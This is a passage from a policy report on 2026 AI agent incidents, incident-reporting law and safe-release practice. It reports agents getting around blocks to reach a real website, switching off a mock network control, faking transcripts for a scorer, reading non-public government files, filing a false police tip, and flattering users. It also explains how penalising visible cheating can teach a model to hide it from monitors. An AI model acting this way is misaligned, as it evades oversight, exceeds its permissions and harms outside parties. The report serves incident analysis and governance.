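They then tried a series of fixes:

- They agreed to move the test to a local copy of the website. On 23 October some agents recognised the copy and reached the real site anyway.
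- After they blocked the addresses the agents had used, an agent got through by another.
- They set up a network control to prevent direct connections. An agent still retrieved public content from the site indirectly.

Each fix closed the known route to the website but left the agents with reasons to look for another. They still had an impossible task, an order never to give up, and some connection to the outside. Trajectory Labs could not make the task possible without abandoning its experiment, but it could have cut the connection before continuing. That would have closed every route, including those nobody had thought of.

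From 26 October, Epoch agreed to further tests in which the agents had internet access, and the agents sent more than 65,000 requests to the decoy. In other tests with no network, agents tried to switch off a mock control on the connection and succeeded in all three complete runs. Because the control was a mock, this is evidence of what the agents would attempt, not of a failure of real isolation.

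Trajectory Labs admitted faults in its procedures and suspended all its safety tests on 2 November, according to Geekweek's *Niewinny asystent?*. It identified the agents as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch has not independently verified this. Agents given an ordinary task and not told to persist might have given up much sooner, so the case is better evidence about the fixes than about how Gemini normally behaves.

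### Checking that the fix works

The Russian-language article *США разработали протокол на случай выхода ИИ-агентов из-под контроля* (2026) reports that the US agencies tell developers to find the root cause of an incident, as well as close the hole the agent used, and to look for the same failure in similar agents. Before agents run again, the developer should rebuild the affected systems from verified copies and confirm that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanisms all work. It should then write down what happened and what risk remains.

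The agencies suggest replaying the incident to find out whether the new controls would have caught it. A developer can feed the agent's recorded actions into the repaired system and see whether an alarm sounds or a control blocks them. This avoids the problem of varying outputs, because the actions are the same each time. If the pharmacy replays the delete command and the server accepts it, the fix has failed.

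A successful replay shows only that the fix blocks the route the agent took before. Trajectory Labs could have replayed the first visits to Epoch's website against its new block and seen the block work, but an agent soon found another way through. Developers also need to give fresh agents the same task and let them choose their own actions, over enough runs to catch a rare behaviour. Even then, agents may recognise the test, as they recognised the copy of Epoch's website, and behave differently.

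Incidents during training need extra care because the repair can affect what the model learns. Reinforcement learning makes behaviour that earns a high score more likely. If an agent cheated its way to a high score and the developer resumes training with that result included, the model may learn to cheat more. The agencies recommend what they call training-safe recovery, in which the developer avoids reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect.

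Punishing the misconduct that monitors can see may teach a model to hide it. Ezell and colleagues cite a 2025 study by OpenAI researchers, who found that this can happen when a model is penalised for reasoning about cheating. Suppose a model cheats 100 times and a monitor that reads its reasoning catches 80 cases. After retraining, the monitor catches 20. The model may now cheat only 25 times, with the monitor still catching 80% of cases, or it may still cheat 100 times, with the monitor missing 80.

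The developer can't distinguish these two cases using only the monitor's count. It also needs evidence that played no part in the retraining, such as logs from the systems the agent acted on. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies also recommend canaries, which are traps placed where an agent should never go. If the monitor's count falls after retraining but agents keep setting off the traps, the agents have probably learned to hide what they are doing.

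## What AI developers must report

A developer can investigate an incident thoroughly without telling anyone outside the company. Whether it must report the incident to a government depends on where it operates and, usually, on how much harm the incident caused. AI incident-reporting laws mainly cover deaths, injuries and catastrophes, so they don't apply to most of the events developers disclosed in 2026.

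### Four sets of rules

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to report any "critical safety incident". Sidhu and colleagues set out the four kinds of event that count:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights without authorisation, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
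- The developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Tests designed to elicit such deception don't count.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. Only the deception clause can cover an event that harmed nobody.

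Developers must report an incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Members of the public can also report incidents, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025). The law firm O'Melveny puts the maximum penalty for a large developer at $1 million per violation.

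Large developers must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They must do this every three months by default, according to another law firm, Wilson Sonsini. These summaries contain estimates of future risk, and a developer could write one without listing any near misses.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The final version uses California's definition of a critical safety incident but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it has occurred.

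The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by the harm done. The makers of the most capable general-purpose models must report one "without undue delay" to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, and to national authorities where appropriate. The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, turns that phrase into deadlines. They run from the moment the developer learns that its model was involved:

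- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm.

These deadlines apply to a first report, and the developer can send the full analysis later. Reports include near misses only as background to a serious incident that has already happened.

The oldest of the four rules covers vehicles. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes on public roads if an automated driving system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash. Under a 2025 amendment, companies must report serious crashes within five days, such as those in which someone dies, someone is taken to hospital or a vehicle hits a pedestrian. They report many of the less serious crashes monthly.

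| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses | Training and testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death, injury or catastrophe; some deception of the developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | Office of Emergency Services | Only under the deception clause | Covered, except tests designed to elicit deception |
| RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours | A new state office | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 |
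| AI Act and code | Serious harm; the code adds cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office and national authorities | Only as background | Unclear for models not yet on the market |
| Crash order | A crash with automation on | 5 days, or monthly | NHTSA | No | Covered on public roads |

The crash order is the easiest to apply, because a company can check whether there was a crash and whether the system was on. Under SB 53's deception clause, a developer has to judge whether its own model has made a catastrophe materially more likely, and the developer has an obvious incentive to conclude that the model hasn't.

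### Was the Hugging Face breach reportable?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The office later said the law was never meant to require AI companies to report every cybersecurity incident.

Snow was clearly right about the first three clauses, since the breach caused no known death, injury or catastrophe. The deception clause is less clear. The agents' faked transcripts were apparently meant for an automated scorer, which could count as part of the developer's monitoring. The exception for tests doesn't obviously apply, because ExploitGym is designed to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI. A materially increased catastrophic risk would be the hardest part to establish. But Snow spoke 16 days before the outside investigators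 published their evidence of the faked transcripts, so his answer may have rested on an incomplete account.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. That bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including one in which a model acted on its own without a user's request. That description fits the July agents better than anything in SB 53, but OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk of critical harm had demonstrably increased.

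OpenAI notified authorities in the EU, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief by Zaheed Kara. The incident best fits the code's category of serious cybersecurity breach. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product, which makes the case for reporting stronger than it would be for the research model alone. If OpenAI became aware of its models' involvement on 20 July, the five-day deadline would have been 25 July. The notification doesn't prove that EU law required one, since a company may report as a precaution. GovAI points out that EU law doesn't require an independent investigation afterwards, or require the developer to share the lessons with its competitors.

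New York's law would probably have led to the same result as California's, had it been in force. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. With a reporting threshold this high, a state that receives no reports can't tell whether developers had no reportable incidents or failed to report them.

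### Where the clock starts

Complaints about late disclosure often combine the time the developer took to notice the event, the time it then took to tell those affected, and the time before the public heard.

Anthropic's false tip to the Philadelphia police has the clearest dates. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that the model submitted it at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, during a test on randomly selected websites. Anthropic found it on 28 September, stopped the tests, and told the police on 7 October. The police and Anthropic both made it public on 9 October. The website had flagged the tip as spam, so it never reached the detectives. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that the police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" unacceptable.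 The actual delay was 81 days, and Anthropic did not know about the tip for the first 72.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI asked an agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent got around blocks on an Australian government statistics portal and read non-public files, though investigators have found no sign that it saw patients' records. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from the agent's first access on 18 June to OpenAI's email on 10 September, but the first date is in US time and the second is in Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on documents tabled in Australia's parliament, puts the breach in the early hours of 19 June, Australian time. The interval is 83 days when both dates are in the same country's time.

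The larger problem with the 84-day figure is that it combines two delays. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, Australian time, 54 days after it happened. It then took another 29 days to email Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That would be a good reason to delay a full explanation, but the agency could have started closing the hole after a two-line warning.

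The dates of the visa applications are less certain. The State Department counted 19 in August and one in May. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* places both months in 2026, while PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the 19 to August 2025. The White House said that in late September 2026 Anthropic discovered the incidents it later reported. The 19 applications went unnoticed for between three weeks and two months if they date from 2026, or for more than a year if PJ Media is right. Anthropic told the department on 8 October and published its report the next day.

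| Case | Event to detection | Detection to notification | Notification to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | About 9 days from the first theft of secrets | Same day | 1 day |
| False police tip | 72 days | 9 days | 2 days |
| Medicare portal | 54 days | 29 days | About 2 weeks |
| Visa form of May 2026 | 4 to 5 months | 1 to 2 weeks | 1 day |

In every row the first interval is the longest or close to it, though the Medicare notice was also slow. None of the laws shortens that interval directly, because their deadlines start only when the developer discovers the incident or learns of its model's involvement. Anthropic would have met a 15-day deadline for telling the police, even though the tip had gone unnoticed for ten weeks. OpenAI would have missed that deadline by 14 days for the Medicare breach. None of the four rules seems to cover the tip, the visa forms or the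 Medicare breach, though.

These deadlines also give developers a reason not to search for incidents. A company that searches old transcripts may find events it then has to report, but if it doesn't search, the deadline never starts. Anthropic found most of its cases in a review begun in July. It looked first for incidents as serious as its earlier cybersecurity breaches and then for milder ones, a sensible order that left near misses until last. A reporting law could require regular searches, or start the deadline when a developer should have known about an event, as the FAA's waiver for pilots does.

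Outsiders can sometimes notice a failure before the developer does. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. But outsiders need to know whose agent they have encountered. When Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it, OpenAI did not yet know that the agent was its own. GovAI therefore wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to its developer.

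### Ninety minutes or nine days

Even a prompt notice can sit unread after it arrives. OpenAI sent its Medicare warning to an inbox for tip-offs from the public at 2:42 a.m. Australian time. Staff at Services Australia first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated the incident low in impact, and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office heard about the incident on 19 September, nine days after the email.

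A phone call to a named security contact might have cut those first 36 hours to an hour or two. Developers and governments would have to exchange these contacts in advance, which is easier than agreeing on what counts as an incident.

Governments may also want to delay publication. On 18 September the agency's head of cybersecurity planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement, according to Information Age. A minister's staff were worried that the company would announce the breach first. OpenAI had published a disclosure framework two days earlier, with a slower track for cases that affect other organisations. Keeping a weakness secret until it is fixed protects the victim, but by 18 September the portal had been offline for three days, so further secrecy helped the government control the announcement more than it helped security.

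### Washington demands disclosure

The Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new AI task force, responded immediately to Anthropic's disclosures. On 9 October it told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, repair any harm and cooperate with those affected, and said the process was "not optional". But the statement named no penalties or means of enforcement, as TVN24's *AI znów poza kontrolą. Model składał wnioski wizowe i fałszywe zgłoszenie zabójstwa* notes. It also set no threshold and no deadline beyond "immediately".

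A few days later, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for developers to report breaches and other incidents. The next day, NIST and two other federal agencies published their voluntary practices, which include channels for sharing near misses with the government. Hoefer wrote on 3 November that Washington was still building both. The task force's process may cover more kinds of incident than the agencies' guidance, since it includes attacks on models as well as actions by them. It does not yet have a legal basis or penalties, so a company that ignores it risks angering the administration but faces no specified fine.

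Congress has passed no general reporting law for AI. Mission Local noted in September 2026 that the United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI. In 2024, Senators Mark Warner and Thom Tillis proposed a public database of voluntary reports on AI security and safety incidents, but their bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. For now, the only American reporting duties that carry penalties and cover frontier models in general come from state laws.

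### What Cruise left out

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her too and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

At the time, the crash order required a first report within one day and an update within ten. Cruise sent both, but neither mentioned the dragging, which staff had known about since the morning after the crash. Cruise representatives met officials and tried to show them the full video, but a poor internet connection interrupted playback in some meetings, and nobody explained what the officials had missed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned about the dragging from another agency, obtained the full footage on 13 October, and suspended Cruise's driverless permits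 on 24 October.

The law firm Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive them. But in November 2024 Cruise admitted to prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. NHTSA had imposed a $1.5 million civil penalty two months earlier.

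Cruise's report was incomplete even though the order had a clear trigger, a short deadline and real penalties. Regulators discovered the omission within weeks because there was video and two agencies compared what they knew. An AI developer's equivalent of the video is a set of transcripts on its own servers, which it may already have deleted, so a false report about an agent would be much harder to catch. This is a good reason for governments to specify which data developers must keep and for somebody independent to investigate the serious cases, both of which GovAI proposes.

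### Should developers have to report near misses?

GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, wants governments to require near-miss reporting, including for events during training, testing and internal use. It also wants regulators to check that developers carry out their fixes and share the lessons.

The Frontier Model Forum made the main case against such a broad duty four months earlier, in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The Forum is an industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It accepts formal reporting for precisely defined incidents but considers voluntary channels generally better for near misses and other early warnings. That arrangement would reduce its members' work and legal risk, but some of the Forum's arguments are sound.

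One of them is overload. The Forum expects a broad or vague trigger to produce so many reports that the important ones are hard to find, and to lead companies to interpret the same words differently. If OpenAI had to file each of its tens of thousands of cases separately, California's emergency office would have to read the same queue with far fewer specialists.

However, a government can avoid most of this by asking for less detail about lesser events. The crash order already requires quick individual reports on serious crashes and monthly reports on many of the others. An AI version could require a prompt report whenever an agent acts on an outside system without permission, and a quarterly table of other near misses by type, with the number of transcripts searched. The table would let a regulator ask why one developer had found 400 cases and another none.

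The Forum's argument about candour is harder to answer. It warns that companies will share less with each other if taking part in a voluntary exchange can trigger a duty to report to a regulator. A detailed report is also useful to the company's opponents in court. Hoefer points out that the facts an engineer most needs, such as what failed and when staff knew, are the same ones a plaintiff or prosecutor would want.

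Lawmakers can reduce that fear with a *safe harbour*, a rule that protects a company from certain legal consequences if it meets set conditions. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposed one for AI reporting in 2024, along with deposits that developers would gradually get back by taking part in good faith. GovAI wants governments to test such arrangements before adopting them widely. If a safe harbour barred all claims over a reported incident, OpenAI's report might prevent Hugging Face from recovering its losses. A narrower version would keep only the report out of court, so the victim could still sue and use the server logs as evidence. It could also exclude late or incomplete reports, so that a company behaving as Cruise did would get no protection. The FAA's waiver for pilots has similar limits.

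Some AI developers already share information voluntarily, but outsiders can't assess how well this works. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to exchange information about weaknesses in models, threats to models, and dangerous capabilities. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found it unclear how the agreement was being used. The Forum now says the agreement's first year led to concrete safety improvements, but gives no examples. An agent that files visa applications during a test doesn't fit neatly into any of the agreement's three categories, although dangerous capabilities include model autonomy.

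Mandatory reporting would not necessarily tell the public more. Critical incident reports are exempt from California's public-records law, according to the legislature's digest of *SB 53*. In 2026 the public learned of the breaches from developers, victims, journalists and government testers, not from the state's reporting system. A mandatory report could help hold a company to account only if a regulator acted on it or published a version of it. Anthropic did not name the affected organisations in its October report, partly at their request, and a regulator could also withhold their names while still naming the developer.

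There are also near misses that no frontier developer could report. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, note that a developer can't observe what people do with a model whose weights anyone can download. They want reporting duties throughout the AI supply chain, including for businesses that deploy agents, and criteria based on how much an agent can do rather than the computing power used to train it. The pharmacy chain would then have a channel for reporting the rejected delete command. It would probably also need a simple form, because a business with no safety staff will not write a root-cause analysis for every near miss.

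GovAI makes the better case for a legal duty to report when an agent reaches an outside party. The victim has a claim to know, and the regulator might catch a developer that stays silent by checking the victim's logs. The Forum's doubts about a legal duty are more convincing for near misses that never leave the developer's systems, because nobody outside could tell that a report was missing. Letting individual engineers report confidentially, with protection that doesn't depend on their employer's consent, would probably reveal more of these internal near misses than threatening fines.

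## When rapid experimentation is acceptable

Software companies often have minor failures because many release new versions every week or even every day, and some of those versions are faulty. Their engineers limit the harm from most mistakes by giving a new version to a few people, watching what happens, and restoring the old version if something goes wrong. AI developers use the same methods for products that can advise people about their health or delete a company's files, where one mistake may do far more harm than a web page that fails to load.

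### Letting a few users go first

A *staged rollout* gives a new version to a small share of users first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. Google's engineers call the first stage a canary. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's guide to running online services, gives the example of a faulty version that fails 20% of the requests it receives. Releasing it to everyone would make 20% of all requests fail, but sending it only 5% of traffic would limit the overall failure rate to 1% (20% of 5%).

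Diluting a fault this way also makes it harder to detect, because an engineer watching the whole service could mistake a 1% failure rate for ordinary noise. Google therefore measures the old and new versions separately, which shows the new one failing 20% of its requests and the old one almost none. Comparing the service before and after a release works less well, because people use it differently on a Sunday and a Monday regardless of the version.

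The team also sets a stop condition in advance, such as a limit on how far the new version's failure rate may exceed the old one's. If the new version goes over the limit, the rollout software can pause the release, restore the old version or alert an engineer. A limit that is too loose will let bad releases through, while one that is too strict will stop good releases until people ignore the check or switch it off.

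*Rollback* means withdrawing a new version and restoring the previous one. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* advises rolling back first and looking for the cause afterwards, which shortens the time users are affected. But later releases can make rollback impractical. In a worked example from Google Cloud, a team did not release a fix until day 16 of a problem, and the fix did not work. By then the team could not practically roll back, because it had released new code every day for two weeks. It suspended releases on day 20.

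The releases stopped because the service had exceeded its *error budget*, the number of failures it may have in a given period. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) sets one for a mobile game. If the team aims for 99.9% of requests to succeed, and players send a million requests in four weeks, the budget is 1,000 failures. A team that exceeds its budget stops all changes except security fixes and repairs of the most urgent bugs until the service is back within its target. If a single incident uses more than a fifth of the budget, the team must hold a formal review. The chief technology officer settles any dispute about the figures.

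Changes cause roughly 70% of Google's outages, according to Thurgood, so pausing them usually removes the main cause. The policy also settles when to pause before anyone has a launch to defend. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's on-call staff had to decide for themselves whether suspicious activity justified interrupting a colleague's test. With an agreed limit, they would only have had to check whether the agents had exceeded it.

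Google's *AI in SRE* still treats error budgets as the industry standard, although the company is now adding strict limits on what AI agents can do when they help run its systems. An error budget counts all failures equally, which is reasonable when a player can repeat the request but makes no sense for some other failures. No hospital would accept a monthly budget of 1,000 leaked patient records, and Google notes that its canary calculation leaves out harms such as data leaks. A budget also covers only the failures somebody thought to count. *Site Reliability Engineering, 2nd Edition* (Beyer, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes a chapter on safety engineering because a major outage can happen without any single component failing.

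A company could make its budget more useful for preventing dangerous failures by counting near misses against it. The pharmacy might tolerate a certain number of mistaken commands that the permission check blocks, but suspend the agent the first time only the backup prevents a loss.

### An update that went to everyone

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows and watches for attacks. On 19 July 2024, at 04:09 UTC, it sent customers new data describing suspicious behaviour. The data required the software to examine a 21st input, but the software supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the software tried to read the missing one. CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many of these ran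 critical services. According to a Reuters report in The Edge Malaysia, the failure grounded flights, took broadcasters off the air and cut people off from healthcare and banking.

According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the mismatch had existed since February but went unnoticed because the earlier tests and updates put a wildcard, which accepts any value, in the 21st field, so the software never had to read it. CrowdStrike had released four such updates in March and April without trouble. Its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) lists those successes among the company's reasons for releasing the July update. Four clean releases would have been weak evidence in any case, and these provided no evidence about the 21st field because none of them required the software to read it.

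CrowdStrike already released changes to its program code in stages, first to its own computers and then to early adopters, and it let customers stay one or two versions behind. But it sent data updates to everyone at once. It designed these updates for a fast response to new threats, and classing them as configuration data rather than code may have made them seem less dangerous. Speed can matter when an attack is spreading, but the company describes the July update as a way to gather information about possible new techniques, so delaying it by an hour or two would probably have done little harm.

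If CrowdStrike had released the update in stages, it would have done much less damage. A first stage covering 1% of the machines that eventually failed would have crashed about 85,000. The fault appeared so quickly and so widely that testing the update on even a few dozen of the company's own computers would probably have revealed it.

The rollback was fast, but it only protected machines that had not yet received the update. Someone had to start each crashed machine in safe mode and delete the faulty file, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*. About 99% of the affected software was back online by 29 July, ten days after the outage. CrowdStrike now sends data updates to a small group first, waits for results before releasing them more widely, and lets customers choose when and where to install them.

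### How many people a fault reaches

A team can estimate the harm from a bad release before making it:

expected harms = users × share exposed × harm rate × days until reversal

The harm rate is the number of harms per user-day, where a user-day is one person using the product for one day. Suppose a product has 100 million users and the developer takes four days to notice a fault and restore the old version.

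| Harm rate | Expected harms, full release | Expected harms, 1% rollout | Chance that the 1% rollout shows none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 100,000 user-days | 4,000 | 40 | Practically zero |
| 1 per 10 million user-days | 40 | 0.4 | 67% |

Staging limits common harms well but often misses rare ones. With the more common harm, the developer sees about 40 cases, stops, and avoids the other 3,960. With the rarer harm, the formula gives 0.4 expected cases, so the chance of seeing none is e^(−0.4), or 67%. A developer who sees none will probably release the version to everybody, and the product will then cause about ten harms a day.

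Extending the trial raises the chance of detecting the rarer harm only slowly. By the rule of three, the developer needs about 30 million user-days for a 95% chance of seeing it. A trial with 1% of users would take a month to reach that total, while a full release would take about seven hours. This is why companies so often discover rare faults just after releasing to everyone.

These figures also assume that the developer hears about every case. If it hears about only one harm in ten, the chance that the 1% rollout shows no sign of the rarer harm rises to 96%. Some harms, such as a person's growing reliance on a chatbot, take longer than four days to develop. Google advises running a canary for at least as long as one unit of work takes to finish, so a four-day trial cannot test an agent on jobs that last three weeks. Agents can also harm people who don't use the product, so for agents it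 would make more sense to count tasks than users.

A developer can look for rare faults without exposing more people. Google describes copying real requests to the new version and discarding its answers. Copying all 100 million users' requests this way would produce about ten answers of the rarer harmful kind in a day, although somebody would still have to recognise them. The method is harder to use for agents because they also act on other systems. Google warns that even artificial traffic could lead a billing system to charge customers' credit cards. Anthropic's model likewise sent real visa applications during a test.

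### Four days of flattery

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the tests the company ran before releasing an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag flattery. OpenAI had no test for flattery in its release process, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

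The company had to choose between good numbers and a few people's unease. It chose the numbers, and later called that the wrong decision.

Including more users in OpenAI's trials would have measured their approval more precisely, but it would not have shown that the approval was part of the problem. One of the changes in training was a new reward based on people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the trials also measured those ratings, along with which answers people preferred. Because people often like a model that agrees with them, the preference that encouraged the flattery in training also made the trials look successful.

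OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Most users therefore had the update for roughly four days, though the flattery was probably milder for the last day or so.

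OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. If a fifth of them used it on a typical day, the exposure was about the same as in the full-release example, 400 million user-days. At one serious harm per 100,000 user-days, 4,000 people would have been seriously harmed. Nobody has published the real rate, which could be much higher or lower. A first stage limited to 1% of users would still have reached five million people a week. That would probably have been enough for complaints to appear, but OpenAI would have had to wait for them before expanding the release.

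Afterwards, OpenAI promised to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a release even when user trials look good. It also said it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to expert testers, sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early, and announce even subtle updates. Letting such problems block a release is probably the most useful change, because the testers had already noticed something. It will work only if managers are willing to delay a popular product because of a concern that nobody can yet measure.

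### What a rollback leaves behind

OpenAI acknowledged that the update could fuel people's anger, reinforce negative emotions and urge them to act impulsively. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) cites widespread reports that the model had supported delusions and destructive ideas. Suppose a man told ChatGPT that he was about to stop taking his medicine, and it praised his courage. If he stopped before OpenAI restored the earlier model, the rollback would not help him. The company would have to find him and correct the advice, and by then he might not trust the correction.

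Fixing the product does not undo other harms outside it, either. A passenger who missed a funeral because of CrowdStrike's update had still missed it after the airline's computers recovered. A company can remove leaked records from its website, but it cannot make strangers forget them or delete their copies. If an agent has deleted the only copy of a database, replacing the agent's model does not bring back the data.

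Rollback may not be possible. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes ways to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model after release, but these work only while the developer controls access to the model and are largely unenforceable once other people have the weights.

Withdrawal can also hurt people who depend on the model. O'Brien and colleagues therefore suggest several measures short of a full shutdown. A developer can bar certain users, limit how often people use the model, remove a feature, or forbid risky uses. In one of their hypothetical cases, a company discovers that people are using its model to run agents for political manipulation. It lowers most customers' hourly request limit but exempts emergency services and energy companies it has already approved. A developer could not draw up that list in the middle of a crisis, so O'Brien and colleagues want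 companies to decide in advance what triggers a restriction, who has the authority to impose it, and what customers will use instead.

### The lives lost by waiting

Delaying a new product can kill people if the product would have prevented deaths, and the case for caution has so far left out this harm. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared selling driverless cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer.

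RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the 500 futures RAND modelled. In the first, Americans can buy autonomous cars in 2020, when the cars are 10% safer than human drivers. The cars are about 90% safer by 2035, do 80% of all driving by 2060, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators hold the cars back until 2040, when they are nearly perfect. People then adopt them faster, and they do 80% of all driving by 2070, but they save only 580,000 lives by that year, 520,000 fewer than in the first future.

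The result held across different sets of assumptions. Kalra and Groves found no future in which waiting saved more lives over the long term. At best, waiting led to a similar number of deaths. In the short term, early introduction was better in most futures but not all.

Very little of this benefit comes from the first cars. If cars 10% safer did a tenth of all American driving, they would prevent about 1% of road deaths, or roughly 370 of the more than 37,000 in 2016. The large reductions in deaths come decades later, when the cars are much safer and far more common. RAND's argument therefore depends on the assumption that selling imperfect cars makes them improve sooner, because they learn from the extra miles.

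Waymo's record raises some doubt about whether that learning requires many cars. Driverless cars are still rare, but Waymo's taxis already have a far lower rate of serious crashes than human drivers on the urban roads where they operate. If a small fleet can improve that much, the wait for a very safe car may be shorter than RAND assumed, and fewer people may die in the meantime. However, Waymo gained its experience on public roads with real passengers, so its record better supports starting early on a small scale than keeping the cars in a laboratory.

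Allowing cars on sale once they are 10% safer would also be hard to apply in practice. RAND acknowledges that no accepted method exists for establishing a car's safety before people use it widely. Even the 8.8 billion miles in Kalra's earlier calculation would be too few to detect a 10% improvement in the death rate. A regulator who set the 10% standard would have to accept weaker evidence or measure a more common outcome, such as injuries.

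Kalra did not want self-driving cars on the road as soon as they were safer than the average driver. She warned that public anger over one crash could halt the industry and lead to more deaths than anything else, and thought the right answer was probably somewhere in between. The suspension of Cruise's permits only partly fits her warning, because Cruise had also left the dragging out of its reports. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, which was developing autonomous vehicles, and said he had no influence on the work.

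Even with these reservations, the argument against waiting for perfection is good for self-driving cars. People already die on the roads in known numbers, so regulators can estimate how many deaths a delay would allow. A bad crash usually kills a few people, and engineers can then correct the software. For a system that could kill thousands in one event, or prevent people from correcting it, adding up average lives saved and lost would leave out the main danger.

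### Changes approved in advance

Medical regulators face a similar choice with software that learns. If a company has to seek approval for every improvement, patients may keep using a worse version for months, but if it can change the software freely, the version doctors use may soon differ greatly from the one regulators examined. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) offers a compromise called a *predetermined change control plan*. The company describes its future changes when it first seeks approval, and if the FDA accepts the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again.

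FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) asks for three things:

- a description of the planned changes;
- the methods for developing, testing and introducing them;
- an assessment of their effects.

A company that sells software for spotting collapsed lungs on X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The plan could specify the kinds of images to use for training, a separate set for testing, and the lowest acceptable detection rate. If a retrained version fell below that rate, the company would keep the old one. Because the company would set the rate before testing, nobody could lower it afterward to approve a version that had taken months to build.

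The FDA wants plans to be limited in scope. The previous edition of its guidance recommended that they include a limited number of specific changes (Baumhardt, 2025, *Small Change*). Some modifications still require a new application (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). According to a summary by PolicyRisk, the law behind the plans also lets regulators require new labels, performance checks, and a notice if the device does not work as intended.

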